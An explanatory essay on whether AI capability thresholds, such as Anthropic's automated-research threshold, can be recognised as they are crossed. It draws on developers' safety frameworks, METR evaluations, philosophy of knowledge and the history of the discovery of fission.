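# Recognising an AI capability threshold as it is crossed, and calibrating the judgement

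## What does it mean to recognise a capability threshold while it is being crossed?

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. In it, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own rate of development "until after it has occurred". A week later, as Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company added that this had already happened to it.

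Such an acceleration is one example of a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability or AI-driven progress that calls for a different response once it is crossed. Precautions that suit a weaker system may fail with a stronger one, so a developer that crosses a threshold without noticing keeps relying on the wrong precautions. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) quotes a related passage of the prospectus, which says that now that Anthropic's models contribute to its research, AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Whether anyone can know of a crossing at the time is partly a philosophical and partly a statistical question, and it now matters in practice because several companies have written policies that depend on the answer.

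### Three things that people call a threshold

For the simplest kind of threshold, someone writes down which ability would matter, and what should follow, before any system has it. Recognising a crossing then means comparing a system with that written description. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this practice. Developers name abilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. They then test whether a new model has any of them.

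A threshold can be a break in a trend, where a measure that has been climbing at a steady rate starts to climb faster. This kind of threshold needs no written definition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For years this horizon doubled about every seven months. A forum post on the data, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the newer doubling time at three and a half months, which raises yearly growth from 3.3-fold to nearly elevenfold. The post also reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that merges many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. No single model crosses this kind of threshold, because it takes several models to show a change in the trend.

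There is also qualitative novelty, where a model does something that no earlier model could do. Benchmarks that predate the new ability don't measure it. The Frontier Model Forum gives computer use and extended reasoning as examples of such novelty, and warns that these abilities may need their own assessment even when the model scores worse than its rivals on the usual benchmarks.

These kinds overlap. The most disputed written line of 2026, Anthropic's, describes a break in a trend.

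### How three developers write the line

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and describes what the developer will do at each. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. One of its thresholds is the point at which AI could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" in research fields where rapid advances might threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this threshold only in AI research.

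A model or a trend can meet this threshold in either of two ways. The first is substitution, meaning that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, measured against two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

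"Double the rate" here means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Over two such years it grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so a year at double the rate would show roughly an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't by itself meet the definition, because doubling the inputs to research may not double its results.

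Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final determination. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic's public risk report leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version. The threshold is quite precise, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" a crossing.

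OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets requirements for two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says it does not deploy models that reach the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI still uses these levels, and in 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. This was a precautionary declaration, which is a weaker claim than saying that a model has those capabilities.

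Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and reserves them for "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". In April 2026 it added another type, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. It applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, and it explicitly determines in its risk assessments whether a risk is acceptable.

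All three companies, then, judge their own models. They have the best evidence, and they also bear the cost of a positive finding.

### Forecasting, recognising, dating, judging significance

People who argue about whether AI has crossed a threshold are often doing different things. A forecast concerns a crossing that has not happened yet. Anthropic made one on November 2, when it wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the automated-research threshold.

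Recognising a crossing means concluding that it has happened, with enough evidence to justify the conclusion and early enough to change what people do. This excludes lucky guesses, which lack the evidence, and most historians' verdicts, which come too late to be useful.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd tries to judge whether AI progress is speeding up while the evidence is still coming in. Anthropic's model Mythos seemed to be ahead of the trend on coding tasks, making about six months of progress in two. Todd had to infer its time horizon from its scores elsewhere, and estimated roughly 40 hours, which is beyond the test's longest task of 30 hours. Todd first considered whether the result was a fluke, because one data point hardly changes the best estimate of a trend. An observer a year later would have several models to compare, but Todd had only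 this one.

Dating a crossing means working out afterwards when it happened, as in the claim that progress sped up in early 2024. Hindsight helps, but it can still leave the answer uncertain. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked back at the models Anthropic had on July 15. Although METR had seen extensive non-public data and had almost four months' distance, it called it only "plausible" that those models had crossed the threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the confidential evidence allowed several plausible readings.

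Significance is also a separate matter, because a model can do something new and impressive that changes little. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates this in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* with a gate that marks the point where a particular actor becomes able to cause a particular harm, such as the release of a lethal pathogen. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder of money, skill, equipment and access, and AI adds some of the rungs. How much a new ability matters depends on which rungs the actor already had.

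The best example comes from biology. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether people could complete the multistage work. Together, these results would count as a crossing if the threshold were writing a feasible protocol, but not if it were completing the laboratory work. In 2026, researchers used AI models of genomes to design thousands of candidate viruses that attack bacteria, synthesised nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. This was new, but it took experts, specially tuned models and a lot of laboratory screening, so it matters more to a well-equipped laboratory than to a novice.

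Even official language can blur the difference between forecasting that a threshold will be crossed and observing that it has been. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" allows the company to declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, and it did so in November 2026 because of what it expected from future models. Readers could mistake such a declaration for a report of something observed.

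### Ways to get it wrong

At any given date a threshold has or has not been crossed, and someone has or has not declared it. That gives four cases.

| | Someone declares a crossing | Nobody declares a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| **The crossing has happened** | Correct declaration | False negative (miss) |
| **The crossing has not happened** | False positive (false alarm) | Correct silence |

The top left cell is slightly too broad because it includes lucky guesses as well as real recognition. The table also leaves out time. Suppose a model crosses a threshold on March 1 and its developer establishes this on September 1. The case counts as a miss in June and a success in October, even though the developer held a false belief for six months. The gap between a crossing and someone justifiably concluding that it happened is called the detection delay.

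A delay in recognising a threshold matters more when capabilities grow faster. If models' time horizons double every seven months, they grow 1.8-fold during a six-month delay. If they double every three and a half months, they grow 3.3-fold, and by the time the developer recognises the old threshold, its models may be well past the next one.

A false alarm about a rising ability may eventually come true. A commentator who announces a crossing every month will one day be right, with no delay. The definition of detection delay therefore needs the word "justifiably", and misses alone are not enough to judge a method.

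Most honest observers would give a probability rather than a flat yes or no. What counts then is calibration, the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the stated things turn out true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 70% chance, about seven of them should happen. But even with perfect calibration, exactly seven happen only 27% of the time, and anything from five to nine is unremarkable. We can therefore learn little about a forecaster from ten judgements, and almost nothing from a single judgement about a single threshold.

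Calibration is not enough for recognition either. If a certain kind of crossing occurs in one quarter out of ten, a person who says "10%" every quarter is perfectly calibrated but has never recognised a crossing. The probabilities must also rise when a crossing occurs. They must be numbers, because nobody can score METR's "plausible", which one reader may take to mean 20% and another 60%.

### Leading and lagging indicators

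Much of the delay comes from the kind of evidence people use. A lagging indicator moves only after the change of interest has happened, while a leading indicator moves before the change shows in results. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that much of its evidence on acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators". Zinner explains that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind the tested models is over.

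Whether a measure leads or lags depends on what it is meant to warn of. The Frontier Model Forum recommends general-knowledge benchmarks as leading indicators, because scores can jump before a specific dangerous skill is discovered. The same scores lag behind a change in the pace of research. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, gives an even earlier signal, because developers can follow it during training, before ordinary benchmarks become useful. But early signals are less closely tied to what they are meant to warn of. Perplexity can improve without any dangerous ability appearing, so anyone who acts on it accepts some false alarms in exchange for less delay.

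METR faced this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. On the report's evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, namely METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It asked Anthropic to report, in future, other evidence that could serve as "more leading indicators of AI progress".

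## Are there reasons in principle why a threshold cannot be known at the time?

Better indicators can shorten the detection delay, but several philosophers have given reasons to think that some delay would remain even with perfect instruments. If they are right, Anthropic's warning that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards applies to everyone, and more testing would do little to remove the remaining delay.

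### Descriptions that need the future

Arthur Danto, an American philosopher, made the best-known argument of this kind in a 1962 article, "Narrative Sentences", and developed it in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down. In 1618 this chronicler can record that rebels in Prague have thrown the emperor's officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War has begun, because that is true only if the war lasts until 1648. Danto called such statements narrative sentences, which "refer to at least two time-separated events" but describe only the earlier one (quoted in Haddock, *Danto's Dialectic*). Nobody can witness an event under such a description.

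Some claims about AI thresholds are narrative sentences, which describe an event in terms of what happens later. "The intelligence explosion began in October" is one. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI keeps improving AI, so the claim is false if the process fizzles out by spring. "Progress sped up in March" is a milder case. A change of pace exists only if it continues for some time after March, so on March 31 there is not yet much of a fact to know.

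Danto's argument implies only a temporary limit on what the chronicler can know. Haddock points out that the chronicle keeps growing, so by 1648 it contains both the start and the end of the Thirty Years War. Only the most recent events have futures that the chronicler doesn't know. The delay therefore lasts as long as the description requires, which is thirty years for the Thirty Years War and one year for a doubled pace of progress defined over a year.

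Danto's argument does not rule out forecasts either. In *Knowledge and Narrative*, Van den Akker distinguishes predicting something from having correctly predicted it. In 1965 a reader of Danto's book might have had good evidence that it would become a classic, but the evidence that it had become one did not exist yet. Similarly, a developer might have good grounds for 90% confidence that an acceleration will last, and that may be enough to act on, even though the developer cannot yet know that it has lasted.

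Whether a threshold can be known at the time also depends on the tense of the verb. Haddock notes that it can be true that someone is writing a book even if writer's block means that no book ever appears. Likewise, "Automation is speeding up our research" can be true in October even if the effect has vanished by December. A company that wants a threshold it can recognise at the time should therefore word it in the present continuous and leave out any reference to where the process leads.

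A recent reply, *What did Danto show?* (2026), separates two obstacles. The first is that the facts may not be settled yet, as with the length of the Thirty Years' War in 1618. The second is that the facts may be settled, but nobody has the concept that would make sense of them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching the rocks of a Welsh valley for fossils, and neither noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that the evidence was no less plain than the remains of a burnt-down house. Similarly, astronomers had photographs of black holes before anyone had the idea of a black hole.

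The difference matters for AI because if a fact is unsettled, the only remedy is to wait, but if the concept is missing, the evidence may already be in a company's test logs, and someone who looks at them differently might see it. *What did Danto show?* concludes that all this has negligible practical importance, since everyone knows that unsettled matters must wait, and current research is usually how people arrive at new concepts. That is fair for historians, who lose little by waiting. A developer is in a worse position, because it may release a model with an ability nobody has thought to name.

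### How well people at the time pick out what will matter

Danto's argument doesn't rule out good guesses. People called the moon landing historic straight away, and historians still agree. To find out how typical this is, *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) compared what American diplomats marked as important in the 1970s with what historians later selected.

They studied 1,952,029 State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. They scored each cable's importance at the time using 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as its secrecy level and whether it required the attention of the president or secretary of state. They judged its importance in hindsight by whether the State Department's historians had included it, decades later, in the official record of American foreign policy. The historians chose 1,723 cables, or 0.09%.

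The researchers also built a rough version of the ideal chronicler. This machine-learning model used thousands of features, including message topics, to learn from the cables of 1973 to 1978 which kinds historians tend to choose. The researchers then tried both methods on the cables of 1979, of which historians had selected 168.

| Cables from 1979 | Diplomats' markings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
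| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Share of picks that historians also chose | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Share of historians' choices found | 10% | 16% |

These are poor results, but the markings were still informative. A cable they picked out was about 42 times as likely as an average cable to enter the official record, and one picked out by the trained model was about 260 times as likely. Both methods did poorly because historic cables were so rare. Risi and colleagues show this by changing the mix of cables and measuring performance with the F1 score, which combines the last two rows of the table and runs from 0 to 1. With one ordinary cable for every historic one, the diplomats' markings scored 0.86, while choosing every cable would have scored 0.67. With 50 ordinary cables for each historic one, the markings' score fell to 0.33, and in the full collection,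 where the ratio was 1,132 to one, it was 0.05.

Closer attention could not have prevented some of the misses. One cable belonged to a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Its author labelled it administrative and did not classify it, and the trained model gave it the second-lowest score of all the cables that historians chose. It became important because later generations cared about something the department treated as a personnel matter in 1979.

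Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". Their data are limited because they use the judgement of one set of government historians to represent that of history, and cables to represent events. Of the trained model's 173 false alarms, 83 were about the same subjects as its hits, so it may often have found the right event but the wrong document. Counting those as hits would raise its F1 score from 0.14 to 0.24, which is still low. A version tuned to avoid misses might find more than 80% of the historic cables, but it would also raise many more false alarms.

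How far this applies to AI depends on what people are looking for. A diplomat in 1979 had more than 300,000 candidates to choose from and no description of what historians would want. A company with a written threshold has named the one thing it's looking for, so its task is more like the one-to-one comparison. But a company that hopes to notice an important new ability nobody predicted, among thousands of odd things its models do, is in a position much closer to the diplomat's.

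### When was oxygen discovered?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked when oxygen was discovered and concluded that the question has no good answer.

There are three candidates for the discoverer of oxygen. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, prepared a fairly pure sample but published too late to influence the others. Joseph Priestley, an English minister and chemist, collected the gas in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was ordinary air with less than its usual quantity of phlogiston, which chemists then believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier, in Paris, started work on the gas after Priestley's experiments, possibly because of a hint from him. In 1775 Lavoisier thought it was air itself in a purer form. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas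 and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted.

If collecting impure oxygen in a jar counts as discovering it, then everyone who ever bottled air discovered oxygen. If the discoverer must also understand what the gas is, even 1777 may be too early, because Lavoisier still believed that oxygen contained a "principle of acidity", an idea that chemists gave up only after 1810. Kuhn argues that this sort of discovery involves recognising both that something exists and what it is. Different people can do these things years apart, so the discovery is a process and any exact date for it is arbitrary.

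Kuhn did allow that a discovery can be dated within limits. Nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774, and somebody had by 1777 or soon after. Three years is a short time in the history of chemistry but would be a long time for AI. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every three and a half months, it would double about ten times in three years, a roughly thousandfold increase.

A better reply is that, on Kuhn's own account, people who already have the right categories can recognise that something is there and what it is in the same instant, although in that case it isn't a new sort of thing. A written threshold is an attempt to have the category ready. A developer that has already decided what would count as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon doesn't need a conceptual revolution to understand a test result.

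Kuhn's gap can still arise when a threshold has a written definition. Anthropic's test for "dramatic acceleration" concerns the cause of a doubling as well as its size. Somebody might establish the doubling and remain unsure for a long time whether AI, more computing power or a few good ideas caused it. That person would be in something like the position of Priestley, who had collected the gas but misunderstood what it was.

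### A slow change and a margin for error

Danto and Kuhn are mostly concerned with what an event means, but an argument by the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson applies even when the meaning is clear. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. He argues that almost no conditions are luminous, not even feeling cold, which looks like a good example.

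Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, describes a woman who wakes up freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends as closely as she can to whether she feels cold, but the change from one millisecond to the next is too small for her to notice. There must be a last moment at which she feels cold, and Williamson claims that at that moment she doesn't know that she feels cold.

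The same reasoning works for an AI system that improves a little every day. Suppose that it is below a certain line on day 0 and far above it on day *n*, and that its developer tests it as carefully as possible throughout. Write C(*i*) for "the system is above the line on day *i*" and K(*i*) for "the developer knows on day *i* that the system is above the line". Then take four assumptions:

1. The crossing is luminous: if C(*i*), then K(*i*).
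2. Knowledge needs a margin for error: if K(*i*), then C(*i* − 1).
3. The system is above the line at the end: C(*n*).
4. The system is not above the line at the start: not C(0).

By the third assumption, the system is above the line on day *n*. By the first, the developer knows this, so by the second, the system was already above the line on day *n* − 1. Repeating these steps one day at a time leads back to C(0), which contradicts the fourth assumption, so at least one assumption must be false. The third and fourth only describe the situation, which leaves the first and second, and Williamson rejects the first.

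The reason for the second assumption is that knowledge excludes luck. The system on day *i* is almost identical to the system on the day before. If the earlier system was still below the line, the developer could easily have thought it was above the line and been wrong. So a developer that announces the crossing on exactly the right day has only made a good guess. For the same reason, on the last day below the line, the developer can't know that the system is still below it.

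3:16 AM's *Why Williamson's Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* applies the same point to schools, where many assessment systems assume that whenever a pupil meets a standard, someone can know it. Companies that test AI models against a capability threshold often make the same assumption.

3:16 AM is right that this encourages too much faith in precise results, but Williamson's argument doesn't by itself establish how large the margin is. Suppose tests can't reliably distinguish two time horizons unless one is at least twice the other. A developer would then have to wait one doubling after the crossing to know it had happened, or seven months at the older rate of growth and three and a half at the newer one. Faster growth shortens the wait, but in both cases the model's time horizon is twice the threshold by the time anyone knows. Longer and more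 careful tests would shrink the margin, though never to zero.

### Does knowledge really need the margin?

Everything that follows from Williamson's argument depends on the second assumption, which Selim Berker, a Harvard philosopher, rejects.

In *Luminosity Regained* (2008), Berker agrees that knowledge excludes false belief in very similar situations. But that rule does not apply to a day when the developer doesn't believe the system has crossed the line. If the developer starts to believe it on the day of the crossing, they had no false belief the day before. Williamson could close the gap by assuming that anyone who believes on one day that the line has been crossed already believed it the day before, but repeating that step enough times implies that the developer believed it on day 0. This is the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single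 grain must be a heap.

Srinivasan defends Williamson with a weaker assumption about how people form beliefs. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks "that's a lot" would be disposed to think the same about 999, even if they sometimes didn't. Likewise, a developer that recognises a crossing today could easily have declared one yesterday on nearly identical evidence. That possibility makes today's correct belief too lucky to count as knowledge.

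Berker's strongest objection is that some states may consist partly in our beliefs about them. If careful reflection guarantees that a person believes she feels cold only when she does, she can't mistakenly believe it in a very similar case where she doesn't feel cold. Srinivasan has a further argument against this objection, but it isn't needed for AI capabilities, because a developer's belief that a model has an ability doesn't give the model that ability. The simpler defence of Williamson therefore succeeds here.

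Berker also warns against asking too much of reliability. No physical light designed to turn red above a certain temperature changes colour at the exact instant the room reaches it, yet we can sensibly rely on one. Srinivasan wouldn't disagree in practice, since she holds that people still know much of the time which condition they are in. A developer can know that a model is well above a threshold, but not that it has only just crossed it, so the developer may set a lower working threshold and accept some false alarms.

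The argument also needs a chain of very similar cases. A model improves gradually during training, but finished versions can differ greatly, and one may be well below a threshold and the next well above it. No finished model would then be close to the threshold, and the developer could recognise the crossing with its first good test.

### Vague words

Williamson's margin would remain even if everyone agreed exactly where the line was. Srinivasan gives the example of a condition that requires at least 100 units of some sensation. A person with exactly 100 units meets it but can't know that she does. Vague words create a separate difficulty, because even complete information may not settle whether they apply.

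Anthropic's policy uses several vague words, among them "substantial", "plausible" and "top-tier". If automation accounts for 2% of a doubling, that is not a substantial part of it, and 70% clearly is. At 20%, two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the part is substantial. Williamson holds that even vague words have exact boundaries, which nobody can know. Many other philosophers think no such boundaries exist. Either way, a company can't find out whether 20% is substantial by testing for another month.

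Anthropic could fix this problem, unlike the margin for error, by writing "at least a quarter" instead of "a substantial part". The number would be arbitrary, and a bad one could do harm, but people would know what they were trying to measure. Until it does, the executives who make the determination have the most freedom to interpret the words in borderline cases, where a neutral rule would be most useful.

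### Waiting for an alarm

People may not act even when they know that something has happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) about this. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can.

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it. When each person sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that people don't want to look foolish by panicking while others stay calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else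 has heard it, so it is socially safe to leave. Yudkowsky argues that no comparable signal will come before artificial general intelligence, and that people who wait for one will wait too long.

The essay also cites cases, such as nuclear fission, in which people close to the work misjudged how near it was. But the argument about permission would hold even if some researchers privately knew what was happening.

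Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She agrees that groups can discourage their members from reacting to danger, but thinks the fire alarm is the wrong model for public discussion of AI. People often ignore real alarms, and they often respond to dangers that have no alarm. Worrying can gradually become more acceptable as more people speak openly.

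Grace's reply seems right about the model. Strangers who share a room for a few minutes have little to go on besides one another's faces, and those calm faces are also some evidence that nothing is wrong. People who have argued about AI in public for years are in a different situation. Yudkowsky's point about common knowledge is still useful because a written threshold can supply some of it. When a company publishes a threshold and later announces that it has been crossed, everyone learns the same thing at once. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 did this only in part because it was a forecast, so anyone who preferred to wait still had a reason to.

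### What a precise line changes

Suppose a policy sets the threshold at a time horizon of 20 hours, on a named set of tasks and with a fixed method of testing. Danto's argument doesn't apply to this threshold, because the definition mentions no later event. Kuhn's argument has little force, because the category is defined in advance and there is no vague word to interpret. Williamson's argument still applies, but it rules out knowledge only near the threshold, within a margin that better tests can reduce.

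A line that requires the pace of progress to double over a year, largely because of automation, is harder to recognise. Danto's argument applies to the year-long period, Kuhn's to the attribution of cause, and the problem of vagueness to the word "largely". Danto's argument and the evidence from the cables apply fully to whether crossing either line will turn out to have mattered. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what people do once they know a line has been crossed, and a precise line helps with that only if they believe the company that reports the crossing.

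## How well did scientists recognise earlier thresholds?

Two experiments led by the physicist Enrico Fermi give some idea of how much it helps to define a threshold precisely. In 1934 his group in Rome split uranium atoms, and nobody realised it for more than four years. In 1942, in Chicago, he started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction almost exactly when he expected to, and recognised it within minutes. Since he led both, a difference in talent can't explain why only the second threshold was recognised at the time.

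### New elements that were not there

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. In 1934 uranium, with 92, was the heaviest element known. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron often becomes unstable and turns one of its neutrons into a proton, which makes it the next element up. Fermi's group fired neutrons at uranium, hoping to make element 93.

In *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, Fermi (1934) reported a confusing mixture of radioactive substances. Three had half-lives of about 10 seconds, 40 seconds and 13 minutes, and at least two others lasted longer. A half-life is the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays, and chemists can use it to follow a substance in quantities far too small to weigh. The group concentrated on the 13-minute substance. They dissolved the uranium, added a manganese salt and made the manganese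 settle out as a solid, which carried the substance with it. When they repeated this with known heavy elements in the solution, those elements stayed behind. This ruled out uranium and most of the elements below it, down to lead (element 82), so Fermi suggested that the substance might be an element beyond uranium.

The argument works only if the substance had to be close to uranium in the periodic table. Physicists had never seen a neutron knock anything heavier than an alpha particle (two protons) out of a nucleus, so they saw no reason to test for anything lighter than lead. The group had in fact found technetium, element 43, which nobody identified until 1937. Technetium behaves very much like rhenium, which chemists wrongly expected element 93 to resemble. Emilio Segrè, who worked on the experiments and later helped discover technetium, explains this in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*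 (1989).

Fermi's paper was more cautious than its reputation suggests. In it, he described the rhenium evidence as not very strong and said any definite hypothesis was premature. His group declined to name the new elements, and the press publicity upset him. But almost all other scientists soon accepted the claim, as Michael Pearson recounts in *On the Belated Discovery of Fission* (2015). In December 1938 Fermi received the Nobel Prize, partly for showing that new radioactive elements existed. Twelve days later, two chemists in Berlin submitted the paper that proved this part of the citation wrong.

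The Rome group mistook its results for evidence of element 93 (a false positive) and missed fission, the splitting of a nucleus into two large pieces (a false negative). The first mistake helped to cause the second, because scientists who thought they had an explanation had less reason to look for another. Neutrons do turn some uranium into element 93, but the group's results weren't evidence of it.

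After the discovery of fission, Segrè made the opposite mistake and took element 93 for a fission product. At Berkeley he found that the substance, which had a half-life of two days, behaved like a rare earth. Rare earths are common among the fragments of split uranium, and he still expected element 93 to resemble rhenium. *Maria Goeppert Mayer's Theoretical Work on Rare-Earth and Transuranic Elements* (2008) recounts that he published his findings as "An Unsuccessful Search for Transuranic Elements".

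### A correct suggestion that nobody tested

Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover rhenium, saw the gap in Fermi's argument within months. In September 1934 she argued that he should have ruled out every known element, and wrote that "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments". The groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew of her article, but none acted on it.

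They had several reasons. Noddack offered no mechanism and didn't calculate the energy involved, as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein points out in Inference's *On the Discovery of Fission*. Segrè later suggested a personal reason, that Noddack and her husband had already mistakenly claimed to have found element 43. The article also appeared in a journal that most physicists didn't read. Leo Szilard, who was searching for a nuclear chain reaction at the time, never heard of it, and Pearson thinks he would certainly have followed it up if he had. Noddack did no experiment either, though Segrè says one would have been quite easy.

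Noddack pointed out a missing test and mentioned fission as one of many things it might find, so this was not simply a case of experts ignoring a correct prediction. The test was worth doing even if fission was very unlikely, because a claim to have made a new element depended on it.

### What hid fission for four years

Physicists had a theoretical reason to reject fission. Charged fragments have to get through an electrical barrier to leave a nucleus, and George Gamow's 1928 theory implies that their chance of doing so falls exponentially as the product of their charges grows. Pearson reports that, on this theory, a uranium nucleus struck by a slow neutron would be 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split into equal halves as to emit an alpha particle. The calculation wrongly assumed that the neutron knocks out one ready-made piece while the rest of the nucleus stays still, which made fission look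 far less likely than it was.

Other parts of the same theory pointed towards fission. By 1933, before Fermi began studying uranium, Werner Heisenberg had estimated how tightly nuclei of different sizes hold together. Apparently nobody applied this to a split uranium nucleus, though doing so would have shown that the split should release a great deal of energy and some spare neutrons.

The instruments could have shown fission, but the Rome group accidentally blocked the signal in one of them. The group was looking for a new source of alpha particles, so it put uranium in front of an ionisation chamber, which detects charged particles. It covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block the alpha particles that uranium gives off anyway, but the foil also stopped the fragments of split nuclei, which would have produced enormous pulses. According to Segrè, a Swiss group with a similar apparatus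 reportedly saw the pulses and blamed a faulty detector. He also admits that the Rome group might not have understood the pulses even if it had seen them.

The division of labour between chemists and physicists made the mistakes harder to notice. Pearson puts most of the blame on the physicists' rule about alpha particles. The historian Ruth Lewin Sime objects, in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* (2015), that the chemists also had a false rule, about how element 93 would behave. Physicists had no pressing reason to question their own theory while leading chemists were sure they had found elements beyond uranium. The chemists used the physicists' theory to interpret their results, so each field treated the other's mistake as an established fact. In a published reply, Pearson accepts the point about chemistry but doubts that correcting the chemists' rule would have been enough, since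 Fermi had also failed to act on another warning sign, the large number of half-lives.

The warnings increased. By 1937 Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found at least nine half-lives, and they had to assume that some nuclei existed in several long-lived forms, which was very unusual. When Strassmann reported signs of barium, element 56, in 1936, Meitner told him to throw the result away. In Paris, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savitch studied a substance with a half-life of 3.5 hours, and in July 1938 they reported that its properties were those of lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but they thought they had slightly separated it from ordinary lanthanum, so they did not conclude that the two were the same. Hahn thought the Paris chemistry was wrong and decided to check it.

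### Barium

During the check, Hahn and Strassmann found substances they took for radium, element 88. Meitner, who was Jewish and had fled to Sweden in July, doubted this and urged them to test the substances more thoroughly.

Radium and barium are chemically so similar that chemists used barium to carry tiny amounts of radium out of a solution. Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, describe how they at first dismissed the possibility that their supposed radium was barium as "altogether too unlikely". They tested it by slowly crystallising barium bromide, a process that concentrates radium in the crystals. The supposed radium stayed evenly spread through the barium. To check the method, they repeated it with genuine radium, which did become concentrated. They then mixed genuine radium with the supposed radium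 in one solution. Only the genuine radium became concentrated, which left barium as the only possibility.

Even so, Hahn and Strassmann wrote that as chemists they ought to call it barium, but that as nuclear chemists they could not yet bring themselves "to take such a drastic step". They acknowledged that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

Hahn and Strassmann found barium when they strongly expected not to, so Segrè goes too far in concluding that "the human mind sees only what it expects". They succeeded because their test could have come out either way, and because they also ran it on genuine radium. After that, doubting the barium would have meant doubting a method they had just seen work.

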